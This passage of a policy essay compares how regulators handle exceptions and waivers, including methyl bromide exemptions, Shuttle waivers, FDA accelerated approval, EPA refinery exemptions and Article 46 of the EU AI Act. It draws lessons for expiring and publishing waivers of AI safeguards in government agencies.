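Each approval covered a stated number of tonnes for a named use in a single year. If a country did not nominate the use again, its allowance for the next year was zero. A committee of specialists in pest control examined each nomination. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, made the country responsible for supplying enough information. If the committee thought farmers could use an affordable alternative for part of the crop, it recommended a smaller amount. If it had too little evidence, it reported that it was "unable to assess" the request and asked for more. The treaty's member countries made the final decision at their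 yearly meeting and subtracted any stocks the country already held. They had also agreed that later requests should not increase consumption except in unforeseen circumstances.

The same treaty has another exception for the same chemical, without these controls. Countries may use methyl bromide to fumigate goods such as timber and fruit for quarantine or before shipment, and they need no yearly approval. They used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024. Some of that is hard to avoid, because importing countries demand the treatment to keep out foreign insects. But the panel thinks several alternatives are safer and work at least as well for pre-shipment treatment. It also reports that many countries still confuse quarantine and pre-shipment uses.

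Critical uses may not have fallen as far as the table suggests. Some farmers were drawing on old stocks, so a smaller request did not always mean that they had switched to something else. Only countries that apply have to report their stocks, and the panel suspects that unreported stocks could total about 1,000 tonnes. Even so, stocks of that size could explain only a small part of the fall from 16,050 tonnes to nothing.

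An annual deadline alone would probably not have achieved this. Small American oil refineries also must apply each year to be excused from renewable-fuel requirements, and the number excused has risen and fallen with changes of administration. The methyl bromide procedure also specified a quantity, put the burden of proof on the applicant and used reviewers who did not work for the applicant's government.

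### The Space Shuttle's waivers

NASA's engineers set detailed requirements for every part of the Space Shuttle. When a part fell short and NASA could not redesign or replace it, managers could waive the requirement and accept the risk.

In February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, and more than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. The board called a system with so many entries "exceedingly difficult to manage".

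The accident began when a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch, and the board did not blame it on one forgotten waiver. But the figures show how little NASA knew about the risks it had accepted. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that the agency then spent two years reviewing every known departure from its requirements, and cut the total from nearly 6,000 waivers to about 500. Many covered parts that no longer flew or had been redesigned, and others were duplicates.

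Most of the waivers were probably harmless, but they made the dangerous ones hard to find. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said the remaining waivers would keep attention on "our real problems". NASA could have had that shorter list years earlier if each waiver had expired unless an engineer asked to renew it, because nobody would have asked to renew one for a part that no longer existed.

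### What happens when an AI waiver's year is up

OMB does not say in M-25-21 what happens if a chief AI officer misses the yearly certification of a waiver. An agency could argue that the waiver continues, since the officer has the power to revoke it and has not done so. A critic could argue that an uncertified waiver is no longer valid, in which case the agency must bring the system into compliance or safely stop using it.

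Certifying a waiver also requires less than granting one. OMB does not ask for a new risk assessment, and officers must report to it when they grant or revoke a waiver but not when they renew one. The easiest course for a busy officer is therefore to certify last year's waiver again, and OMB might never learn whether the officer did.

Under the same memo, the council of chief AI officers, which coordinates AI policy across agencies, ends five years after the memo's date unless OMB's director authorises it to continue. OMB could add a one-sentence sunset for waivers too, ending each waiver after twelve months unless the chief AI officer renews it on evidence gathered during those months and reports the renewal to OMB.

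The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also has an expiry date, but for the rule, not for exceptions to it. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2012 version was valid for up to ten years, and the department reissued it in 2017 without substantive change. The replacement came in January 2023, ten years and two months after the original, and is also valid for up to ten years.

Letting a waiver lapse restores a safeguard, whereas letting a rule lapse removes one. If the directive lapsed because nobody renewed it, senior officials would no longer have to review certain weapons. A drafter who wants to keep a safety rule up to date should therefore set a deadline for reviewing it but keep the old text in force until a new one replaces it. Waivers granted under the rule should lapse.

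### Whether the calendar or an event should start a review

AI can change a lot in a year. The largest developers release new models every few months, and Anthropic has found that stronger models can come out before a long laboratory trial of an earlier one has finished. Many agencies also buy AI from a supplier, who may change the underlying model without renaming the product.

Suppose an agency uses AI to sort disability claims. In January its chief AI officer waives one of the required safeguards, citing six months of low error rates. The supplier replaces the model in March, July and November. When the officer certifies the waiver the following January, those error rates come from a model that was replaced ten months earlier.

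OMB does require officers to reassess a waiver between certifications after "significant changes" in the circumstances of the AI's use. In this example, the model has changed, but the same clerks are using the product for the same claims, so an officer could reasonably conclude that neither the conditions nor the context of its use has changed.

The weapons directive handles this better. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2023 version requires a fresh review of an approved weapon if its algorithms change substantially, even if its mission stays the same. A substantial change in its mission, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures also requires one.

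"Significant" and "substantially" are still matters of opinion, and the people who form the opinion usually want to keep using the system. A drafter can avoid much of the argument by choosing events that appear in ordinary records:

- the supplier installs a new version of the model;
- the system gains a power it lacked, for example to send payments where it previously only drafted them;
- the agency starts using it on a new group of people;
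- the system causes or nearly causes harm of a kind that the waiver lists.

The supplier's contract would have to require notice of new versions, because otherwise the agency may not know about them. The waiver should also specify what happens after that notice, for example that the agency has 30 days to repeat the tests it relied on before the waiver lapses.

Some changes happen without a distinct event. Fraudsters gradually learn how to fool a detection system, and clerks who checked every recommendation in the first month may check only one in ten by the sixth. An agency can also fail to record an incident, or treat each one as too small to count. A yearly date catches these cases, though late. For AI, events should therefore normally be the main trigger, with a yearly date as a backstop for changes nobody noticed.

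### The reviewers' workload

Agencies might fear that automatic lapse would overload their staff with renewals. The default's effect on workload is easy to misjudge, so an example is useful.

Suppose an agency has 40 waivers in force and grants 20 new ones every year. Each January, half of the holders no longer need their waivers, because they have finished the missing tests or retired the system. A full review takes one reviewer ten working days. The agency has two reviewers who each work 200 days a year, so they can complete 40 reviews a year. They review new applications first, because those applicants are waiting.

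If waivers lapse, holders who no longer need one do not reapply. The reviewers receive 20 renewal applications and 20 new ones, which is the most they can handle. For simplicity, this example assumes they grant all 40.

If waivers continue by default, nobody has a reason to report that one has become unnecessary. The reviewers would have to check all 40 old waivers to find the unnecessary ones, and they have time for only 20. They cancel the ones they find, about ten in the first year, and the rest remain in force.

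| Year | Lapse: reviews due | Lapse: waivers at year's end | Continue: reviews due | Continue: reviews missed | Continue: waivers at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 58 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 78 | 38 | 65 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 85 | 45 | 71 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 91 | 51 | 77 |

After five years under the second default, the agency has 77 waivers, and about 37 of them are unnecessary. The reviewers have worked just as hard as under the first default. Unnecessary waivers can still do harm, because a later manager may find one and use it to skip a test for a different version of the system.

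The result depends on how many holders drop out. If only a quarter do so each year, automatic lapse produces 50 reviews in the first year and about 70 in the fifth, while the office still has time for only 40 a year. Ten holders with a good case would then lose their waivers in the first year because the office was too small to review them. The agency could hire more reviewers or give low-risk systems longer terms. It could also borrow from the water rule and let a waiver lapse only if its holder fails to submit complete evidence on time, but it would then need a firm limit on how long a waiver stays in force while the application awaits review.

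Reviewing waivers after each new version of a model would add far more work. With 40 waivers and three new versions of each model a year, the agency would need 1,200 working days for 120 extra reviews, and it has only 400. But most new versions don't need a full review. If the holder repeats the original tests and a reviewer spends half a day comparing the results, the 120 checks take 60 days, the same as six full reviews. The reviewers would then look closely only at systems that had got worse.

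### The case against short terms

Frequent reviews can become a formality. A reviewer who approved a waiver last year and has many others to read is tempted to copy the old reasons. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found this at NASA, where managers held a formal review before every flight. Foam had struck another Shuttle two missions before Columbia's last flight. At the next review, managers repeated earlier assessments that foam was not a danger and approved the launch. The official who led Columbia's mission management team later called that analysis "lousy", and the board concluded that NASA had "rubber-stamped" the decision to fly.

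Methyl bromide exemptions were also renewed repeatedly, despite annual reviews. Canada asked for 5.261 tonnes for strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island almost every year from 2011 to 2021, and usually got it. Its requests then fell, and in June 2025 its own pesticide regulator cancelled the use of the gas on soil (Farms.com, 2025, *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*). The treaty's reviews may therefore have done little to end the use of the last few tonnes.

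Short terms also make planning difficult. A company that may lose its exception next year might spend its money on lawyers instead of on a better system that takes three years to build. Some needs don't fit an annual cycle. Airliners still carry halon 1301, a gas that puts out fires but damages the ozone layer. They rely on recycled supplies, which the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel expects to run out around 2035, give or take four years. If countries then want to produce more, they will have to apply for an exemption. The panel warns that no individual country will be able to work out its aviation needs year by year, and suggests that members consider changing the procedure.

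These are good reasons to base a waiver's length on how long the obstacle will last. If every testing laboratory is full until June, an extension should end in June. An agency that needs two years to replace an old system could have a two-year waiver with stages it must complete along the way, much as the water rule uses planned pollution controls as milestones. A longer waiver is safer if a new model or an incident can still end it early.

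The risk of rubber-stamped or copied renewals is a weak reason to let waivers continue by default. A reviewer who rubber-stamps a renewal has at least signed it, whereas more than a thousand Shuttle waivers went a decade without a renewal signature. Renewals are also harder to copy if the form asks for new information, such as the past year's error rates, the incidents, and what the holder has done to stop needing the waiver. A different reviewer each time would help too, since people seldom like to overrule themselves.

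Some uncertainty about renewal is useful, because a grower who is sure of getting methyl bromide next year has little reason to test alternatives. But people who depend on the system should not bear that uncertainty. If a hospital's waiver for infection warnings lapsed at midnight, nurses would lose the warnings before anyone had arranged extra checks on patients. The hospital should have to write a shutdown plan when it first applies, including the staff and number of days the shutdown would need, and rehearse it before each renewal.

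## Exceptions granted on the promise of later evidence

A regulator can let a product into use before its maker has supplied the usual evidence that it works, on condition that the maker supplies it later. This is a form of extension, because the maker still has to meet the full requirement. OMB did something similar for AI in 2024, when it gave federal agencies up to an extra year to put safeguards in place for some uses. The risk is that the evidence may never arrive, or may show that the product does not work. The United States has approved drugs on these terms since 1992, so researchers have been able to track how often the evidence arrived and what the FDA did when it didn't.

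### How accelerated approval works

To win regular approval, a company normally has to show that patients who take its drug live longer, feel better or function better. In the early years of AIDS, many patients would have died before trials could show such benefits. The FDA therefore created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions with few other treatments. It accepts a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure such as tumour shrinkage, if the measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to test for the benefit itself. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

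Accelerated approval can save valuable time. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) notes that the maker of the cancer drug Keytruda credits the procedure with getting it to patients about three years sooner. But the paper also describes approvals that rested on very weak substitutes. Children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack a muscle protein called dystrophin, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise it to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. In 2016 the agency approved Exondys 51, which had produced less than 1%. The company still sells the drug, although it missed its deadline for confirming that it works.

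A surrogate measure can also miss harm. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it seemed to delay tumour growth. Four later trials found no benefit. Patients did not live longer, partly because the treatment killed some of them, and measuring tumour growth could not have revealed that harm.

### How late the evidence came

In 2022 the health department's Office of Inspector General checked whether companies were finishing their confirmatory trials. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021. As of May 2022, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

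Some delays are not the company's fault. BioPharma Dive reported that the main causes included changes in the standard treatment, which can make a trial's comparison out of date, and sales of drugs from one company to another. But a company has little reason to hurry. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs behind the 35 late approvals, an average of about $250 million per drug per year. A company could lose that revenue if it finishes a trial and the trial fails. The leukaemia drug Clolar spent nearly 18 years on the market with its most important confirmatory trial incomplete, according to OPB's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023).

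Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues found that companies had missed the due date for more than half of the confirmatory studies for drugs approved from 2012 to mid-2021, and had faced few consequences (reported in Eglovitch, 2023, *Study*). This share is higher than the OIG's, probably because it includes studies that companies finished late, while the OIG counted only those still unfinished.

The most recent count, from January 2026, is in Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*. They searched the FDA's database and found 24 confirmatory requirements that were due before the end of 2025 and still open, 20 of them for cancer drugs. The median delay was about 4.6 months, but seven requirements were more than a year late, one of them by 59 months. One of the drugs treats a type of lung cancer that about 35,000 Americans have. Dardouri and DiStefano counted individual requirements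 and the OIG counted drug applications, so the two totals can't be compared to measure how much the backlog has shrunk.

### How many patients benefited

A trial that ends on time may still leave the main question open. Edward Cliff and colleagues at Harvard studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, long enough ago for the trials to have finished. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) gives the results as percentages, which work out as follows:

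| Outcome | Uses, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Trials had shown a clinical benefit | 20 |
| FDA had converted to regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Trials still under way, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

At least nine drug uses won regular approval without evidence of a clinical benefit. The FDA often accepted a second surrogate in place of the real outcome, and in one case it converted a drug to regular approval after the trial's results were negative. Cliff pointed out that once the agency converts an approval, it loses much of its leverage to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

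*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 166 cancer-drug uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, companies or the agency had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still pending. Only 34 of the 102 converted uses had a confirmatory trial that showed longer survival. Of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life, 14 found an improvement.

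These figures somewhat understate how many of the drugs work. In many cancer trials, patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which narrows the difference in survival. A drug can also be worth taking because it is gentler than chemotherapy. But a company whose trial cannot detect longer survival has not delivered the evidence patients were waiting for.

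Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what patients gained from early access. They combined insurance claims with trial results for 90 uses approved from 2012 to 2020, and modelled how long Medicare patients would have lived without the drugs. Of the roughly 179,000 people who received the drugs early, about 45% got one that extends survival, and 17% got one that the FDA or its maker later withdrew for that use. Together the patients gained about 76,000 years of life, and Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion.

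Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of those years, and the other 87 together produced about 24,000. If the FDA had required full proof for every drug, it would have delayed the three best along with the rest, and nobody could have been sure in advance which they were. This is a good argument for keeping accelerated approval, but also for quickly ending the approvals of drugs that fail, since most approvals add little to the total.

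### Why Makena took twelve years to remove

In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. An early trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. The company still had to show that the drug made babies healthier.

The results of that trial came out in 2019. Among its roughly 1,700 women, those who received Makena were about as likely to give birth early as those who received a placebo, and their babies were no healthier. Most of the women lived outside the United States, largely because American doctors were already prescribing the drug and few patients wanted to risk getting a placebo. The company then argued that the results might not apply to American women at higher risk. The FDA's early approval had made the drug harder to test and given the company a reason to dispute the results.

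In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw Makena. The manufacturer would not remove the drug voluntarily, and the law let the company keep selling it until the agency held a hearing and made a final decision. The hearing took place two years later, and the outside experts voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, according to WNYC's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth*. In January 2023 the presiding officer sent her recommendations to the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*), and they withdrew the drug on 6 April.

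The process took 30 months, and the company spent about 24 of them waiting for a hearing while it kept selling the drug. The experts' vote was not close. A company in this position gains from asking for a hearing even if it expects to lose.

The manufacturer eventually agreed to withdraw the drug but asked for several months to wind down, so that women could finish their treatment. The FDA refused, as Fortune (2023) reported. FDA staff had concluded that there was no reason to accept side effects such as blood clots and depression from a drug with no confirmed benefit. The decision also ended the approval of generic versions. FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) lists eight generic applications, all of which had depended on the original approval.

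Some of Makena's problems may go back to its original approval. In January 2025 the OIG published a review of 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including Makena's. Problems across the three included poor records of meetings with companies and approvals despite internal objections (Pharmacy Times, 2025).

### The reform of 2022

Congress tightened the procedure in December 2022, after a dispute over Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA's advisers had voted against regular approval because the evidence of benefit was too weak. The agency gave the drug accelerated approval instead, and three advisers resigned. Accelerated approval is meant for drugs that companies have not yet had time to test fully, but Aduhelm had already been through large trials without a convincing result.

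The new law made three main changes:

- The FDA can require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval.
- Companies must report on their trials every 180 days, where they previously reported once a year.
- The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug, with a shorter appeal.

The agency explained in later guidance that a trial counts as under way if the company has started enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is making progress towards it.

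Tibau and colleagues' figures support the first change. Drugs took a median of 2.8 years to win regular approval when the confirmatory trial was already under way at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between companies rather than from the timing, since a company with a promising drug and plenty of money is more likely to start early. The reform also cannot speed up every drug, because 79% of the converted drugs had met this condition before Congress made it law. Still, drug manufacturers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that starting early makes it easier to recruit patients, for the reason Makena's maker discovered.

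The FDA can excuse a company from starting its confirmatory trial before a drug is approved. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a disease that fewer than 150 Americans have, and let the company wait until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients in the trial. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so without this exception patients might have had neither the drug nor the trial.

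There is little evidence on whether the new procedure speeds up withdrawal, because companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals in the history of accelerated approval. Under the old procedure, Makena's withdrawal took 30 months and Avastin's took 11. Under the new one, the withdrawal of Pepaxto, a treatment for blood cancer, took seven months, much less than Makena's but only somewhat less than Avastin's.

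The FDA withdrew six approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and 25 more by early 2026, usually with the company's agreement. The new law does not account for all of this increase, because the agency had already begun to press companies harder. The OIG's 2022 review, published before the reform, found that half of all withdrawals had happened since January 2021.

The FDA withdrew its approval of the cancer drug Zepzelca less than four months after the results of a trial were announced, but by then the drug had been on sale for more than six years. The agency had approved it in June 2020 for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown despite chemotherapy. Attobrah (2026) explains in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that the drug's maker then compared it with older chemotherapy in a trial of 724 people. Patients who took Zepzelca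 alone lived a median of 8.7 months, against 10.7 months for those on the older drugs, though they had fewer serious side effects. The company announced the results on 12 June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September.

Congress did not extend these changes to the other studies that the FDA orders after approval. In 2021 the agency gave regular approval to Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, and required a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21 (Hilzenrath 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the harms the study was supposed to measure.

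### Emergency use authorisation

In an emergency such as the coronavirus pandemic, the FDA can act on less evidence than accelerated approval requires. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The agency may then authorise an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and no adequate approved alternative exists.

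An emergency use authorisation ends when the emergency declaration ends, or earlier if the FDA revokes it. In March 2020 the agency authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with Covid. It revoked the authorisation about eleven weeks later, in June, after trials had found no benefit. Makena, by comparison, was withdrawn four years after its failed trial.

An emergency authorisation also gives the company a better incentive to finish its trials promptly than accelerated approval does. To keep selling the product after the emergency, the company has to win ordinary approval, so it loses money by delaying its trials. A company with accelerated approval can keep selling until the FDA acts.

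An exception tied to an emergency declaration can last until somebody ends the declaration. The US government let the Covid public health emergency expire in May 2023, but emergency use authorisations continued because they depended on a separate declaration with no fixed end date. Drafters who tie an exception to an emergency declaration should therefore give that declaration an expiry date.

### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

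A supplier must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk AI system in the European Union. The assessment checks whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Suppliers can do the assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, but some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessor.

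Article 46, *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, lets a national authority permit a particular system before its assessment is finished. The supplier must justify its request, and the authority may agree only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect human life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure. The permission applies only in that country and for a limited period, and the supplier must finish the assessment "without undue delay". In urgent cases, police and civil protection agencies can start using a system and request permission during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

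The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 therefore postpones the formal assessment but does not lower the standard. In practice, an official has to predict the result of that assessment.

| | Accelerated approval | Emergency use authorisation | Article 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence accepted at first | A surrogate endpoint | Reason to believe the product may be effective | The authority's own conclusion that the system complies |
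| Evidence owed later | A confirmatory trial | What ordinary approval requires, if the maker wants to sell after the emergency | A finished conformity assessment |
| What ends it | The FDA withdraws it | The declaration ends, or the FDA revokes it | The limited period runs out |

No record exists of how authorities use Article 46, because the EU's high-risk duties have not begun. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties but left the article unchanged. Lawmakers chose the delay because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and they gave AI in products such as lifts and toys until August 2028. If outside assessors are still scarce when the duties begin, suppliers of biometric systems will be tempted to present an ordinary wait for assessment as an exceptional threat to public security.

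### What the drug record implies for enforcement

Suppose an earthquake overwhelms a country's emergency telephone service, and the government wants to use an AI system to decide which calls to answer first, but the supplier has not finished assessing it. The authority can avoid several of the FDA's problems through the terms it sets when it grants permission.

The authority should check that the assessment has already begun. Article 46 allows use only while the assessment procedures "are being carried out", which an authority can reasonably read as excluding a supplier that only plans to start. The supplier could show a timetable, the names of the staff doing the work and the tests completed so far. A report every 180 days would be far too infrequent for a permission that might last three months, so the authority should ask for one every two weeks.

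The authority should also name an end date, because Article 46 sets no maximum duration. If the permission lapses automatically on that date, the supplier has to persuade the authority to renew it. Makena's maker, by contrast, could keep selling its drug until the FDA completed the case against it. The supplier of the emergency system can still have a hearing, but the system would stay switched off in the meantime.

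The hardest task is holding the supplier to the original standard once the system is in use. The FDA converted at least nine of Cliff's 46 approvals without evidence of a clinical benefit, though it had years to insist on it. The authority should write down which tests the system has to pass, and with what scores, before anyone knows the results. It should also refuse a supplier whose system has already failed an assessment, or Article 46 will become a second chance for rejected products, as accelerated approval did for Aduhelm.

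A strict end date could force a useful system out of use because an assessor was slow. Deadlines like this are a serious problem for drugs, since a trial that measures survival can take years however hard the company works. An AI assessment is mostly testing and documentation, so a supplier has fewer excuses for being late. If an outside assessor causes the delay, the authority can extend the permission by the same number of days.

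### Where AI differs from drugs

The Zepzelca that patients took in 2026 was the same substance that the FDA had approved in 2020, so the trial's results applied to it. But an AI supplier may replace the underlying model during the assessment, which would then describe a system that nobody uses. Under the 2026 regulation, systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them until the supplier makes a significant change to the design. An authority granting permission under Article 46 could similarly limit it to one version.

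Cancer researchers also have survival, a measure of benefit that nearly everyone accepts because patients want to live longer and deaths are easy to count. Few AI systems have a comparable measure. A system that ranks job applicants might be fast and consistent but worse for older candidates, and people disagree about how to weigh these results. A conformity assessment doesn't settle such questions, because it can confirm that the supplier has managed risks and documented its data without showing that anyone is better off.

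For the emergency calls, the authority could choose a measure of the outcome itself, such as the share of life-threatening calls that the system wrongly puts at the back of the queue. Evidence would then arrive much faster than in medicine. If the service takes 1,000 calls a day and 2% are life-threatening, it handles about 600 life-threatening calls a month. If the system misplaces 30 of them, its error rate is about 5%, and officials could be fairly confident that the true rate is between 3% and 7%. They would have this estimate before the first month's permission ran out, provided that someone checked what happened to each caller.

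There is therefore less excuse for leaving AI unproven, and the case for taking the risk at all is also weaker. A patient with advanced cancer can weigh an uncertain drug against the alternatives and refuse it, but someone who calls an ambulance does not choose the software that ranks the call and probably doesn't know it exists.

### Where the comparison holds

Regulators find it hard to remove a product once people depend on it. In 2023, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The drug missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the agency granted regular approval for children who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the company stop all shipments. Parents campaigned to get the drug back, and the agency soon allowed it again for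 patients who can walk.

An emergency service can become dependent on an AI system in the same way within months if it moves its experienced call handlers to other work. The authority would then hesitate to switch the system off, even after bad results, and would have no current human performance to compare it with. Makena's maker had a similar problem when it struggled to find American women who would accept a placebo.

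The authority could prevent both problems by requiring the service to have people rank a random tenth of calls for as long as the permission lasts. The service would then keep enough trained staff to take over from the software, and each week's calls would show whether the software was doing better than the staff.

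## Publishing exceptions and the reasons for them

An end date or a promised test is easier to enforce when people outside the agency know about it. Suppose a regulator excuses one developer from the hypothetical ninety-day test and publishes the decision. A rival can object that its own model is no different, and a security researcher can point out a danger that the regulator missed. Later applicants can see which arguments worked, and an official who wants to treat them differently has to explain why. Companies with a weak case may not apply if they expect competitors and reporters to read it. But if the published decisions show that the regulator accepts almost any excuse, more companies will apply.

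A useful notice states who received the exception, which requirement it lifts, why, and for how long. Rivals need the reason to judge whether they qualify too, and outsiders need the end date to notice when an exception continues past its term. The regulator should also publish a running total, because waivers that each look reasonable can together leave few companies under the rule. ACUS suggests that agencies consider explaining a few representative decisions, so that applicants can see what is likely to qualify.

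### Refinery exemptions from the renewable-fuel rule

In 2005 Congress required petrol and diesel sold in the United States to contain a minimum amount of renewable fuel, such as ethanol made from maize. Each year the EPA converts the national amount into a percentage of every refinery's output. A refinery complies by handing in credits, which it earns by blending renewable fuel or buys from companies with credits to spare.

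Congress exempted all small refineries until 2011 and told the Energy Department to study whether the rule would cause them "disproportionate economic hardship". According to the EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026), the department found in 2009 that no small refinery would suffer such hardship. Congress asked it to look again and consult the refineries. In 2011 the department found hardship at 14 of them, and the EPA extended their exemptions by two years.

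The law also lets a small refinery apply for an extension "at any time". It sets no final year for extensions and does not define hardship, so the temporary exemption never had to end. EPA officials wrote no procedures for deciding these requests because they expected the programme to last only a couple of years, according to GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors. A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, whoever owns it. In August 2026, the EPA wholly or partly exempted refineries owned by Chevron and Phillips 66.

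For each year from 2013 to 2015, the EPA excused at most eight refineries, about half of those that applied. It then excused 19 for 2016, 35 for 2017 and 31 for 2018, nearly all the applicants. Congress had suggested that the agencies were too strict and told the Energy Department to recommend half an exemption for any refinery that showed either unusually high costs or a threat to its business. The department had previously looked for both. For 2018, the EPA granted full exemptions even when the department recommended half. Industry representatives told GAO that the exemptions for 2016 led more refineries to apply in later years.

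Who bears the cost of an exemption depends on when the EPA grants it. Suppose 100 refineries each make one billion gallons of fuel. The EPA wants ten billion credits, so it sets the percentage at 10%. If it later exempts ten refineries, the total falls to nine billion credits, and makers of renewable fuel may lose sales. If the EPA had expected those exemptions, it could have set the percentage at about 11.1%, and the other 90 refineries would have supplied the missing one billion credits.

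The EPA granted the 2018 exemptions after setting that year's percentage at 10.67%. The exemptions covered 13.4 billion gallons of petrol and diesel, which removed about 1.43 billion credits from the requirement. Experts told GAO that this probably did not affect the ordinary 10% ethanol blend, but that it reduced demand for biodiesel and for blends with more ethanol. Refinery representatives replied that the effect was small.

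During the surge, the EPA did not say which refineries it had excused. Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* explains that the agency treated applicants' names and its decisions on them as confidential business information. Even the number of exemptions was secret when a biofuel trade association sued over press reports that the agency had relaxed its criteria. The court dismissed the case because the law required the association to challenge a particular decision, and it had challenged a general pattern of them. Challenging a particular decision is hard when the agency conceals its decisions. The EPA later put totals on its website, and in August 2019 it issued a memo setting out its new criteria. It acknowledged in court that opponents could challenge the memo.

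Secrecy can also distort the market for credits. A refinery that learns of its exemption first can sell credits before other traders realise that demand has fallen. The EPA now intends to release decisions and market data to everyone at the same time, according to its *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions*.

### The courts and the reversals

Biofuel groups did manage to challenge three exemptions. In January 2020 an appeals court struck them down, partly because it thought only a refinery with an unbroken series of exemptions could receive an "extension". The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *HollyFrontier v. Renewable Fuels Association* (2021). According to SCOTUSblog's *HollyFrontier Cheyenne Refining, LLC v. Renewable Fuels Association* (2021), a refinery can obtain an extension even if it did not seek an exemption every year. A refinery could therefore regain a temporary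 exemption years after it had lapsed.

In 2022, under a new administration, the EPA refused 105 petitions for the years 2016 to 2021, including 31 for 2018 that it had earlier granted. It reasoned that refineries recover the cost of credits by charging more for fuel, so none of them suffers hardship. GAO found that the EPA had not properly checked its assumption that every company pays the same price for credits. GAO examined individual trades and found that smaller traders paid slightly more for ethanol credits than larger ones, by a little over 1% in one comparison. A refinery could not have shown this, because the EPA does not publish the prices competitors pay. An applicant may therefore need the regulator to publish data as well as decisions.

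In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the refusals, in part because the EPA had not shown that each refinery recovered its costs. An appeals court in another region had already ruled against the agency. In *EPA v. Calumet* (2025), the Supreme Court settled only which court should hear these disputes. A challenge to a decision about one refinery normally goes to a regional court, but it goes to Washington if the EPA's main reason applies nationwide and the agency publishes a finding to that effect. Having one court review that reason makes similar refineries less likely to get different answers.

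The EPA then worked through its backlog. The table shows its largest sets of decisions since 2022.

| Date of decisions | Petitions | Full exemption | Half exemption | Refused or ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and June 2022 | 105 | 0 | 0 | 105 |
| July 2023 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 35 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 5 |

The August 2025 batch covered 2016 to 2024 and included many petitions that the EPA had refused before. According to the EPA, it freed refineries from 5.34 billion credits. But credits expire, and *Seven Points on EPA's SRE Decision*, published by the biofuel trade group Growth Energy, put the number that refineries could still use at 1.41 billion.

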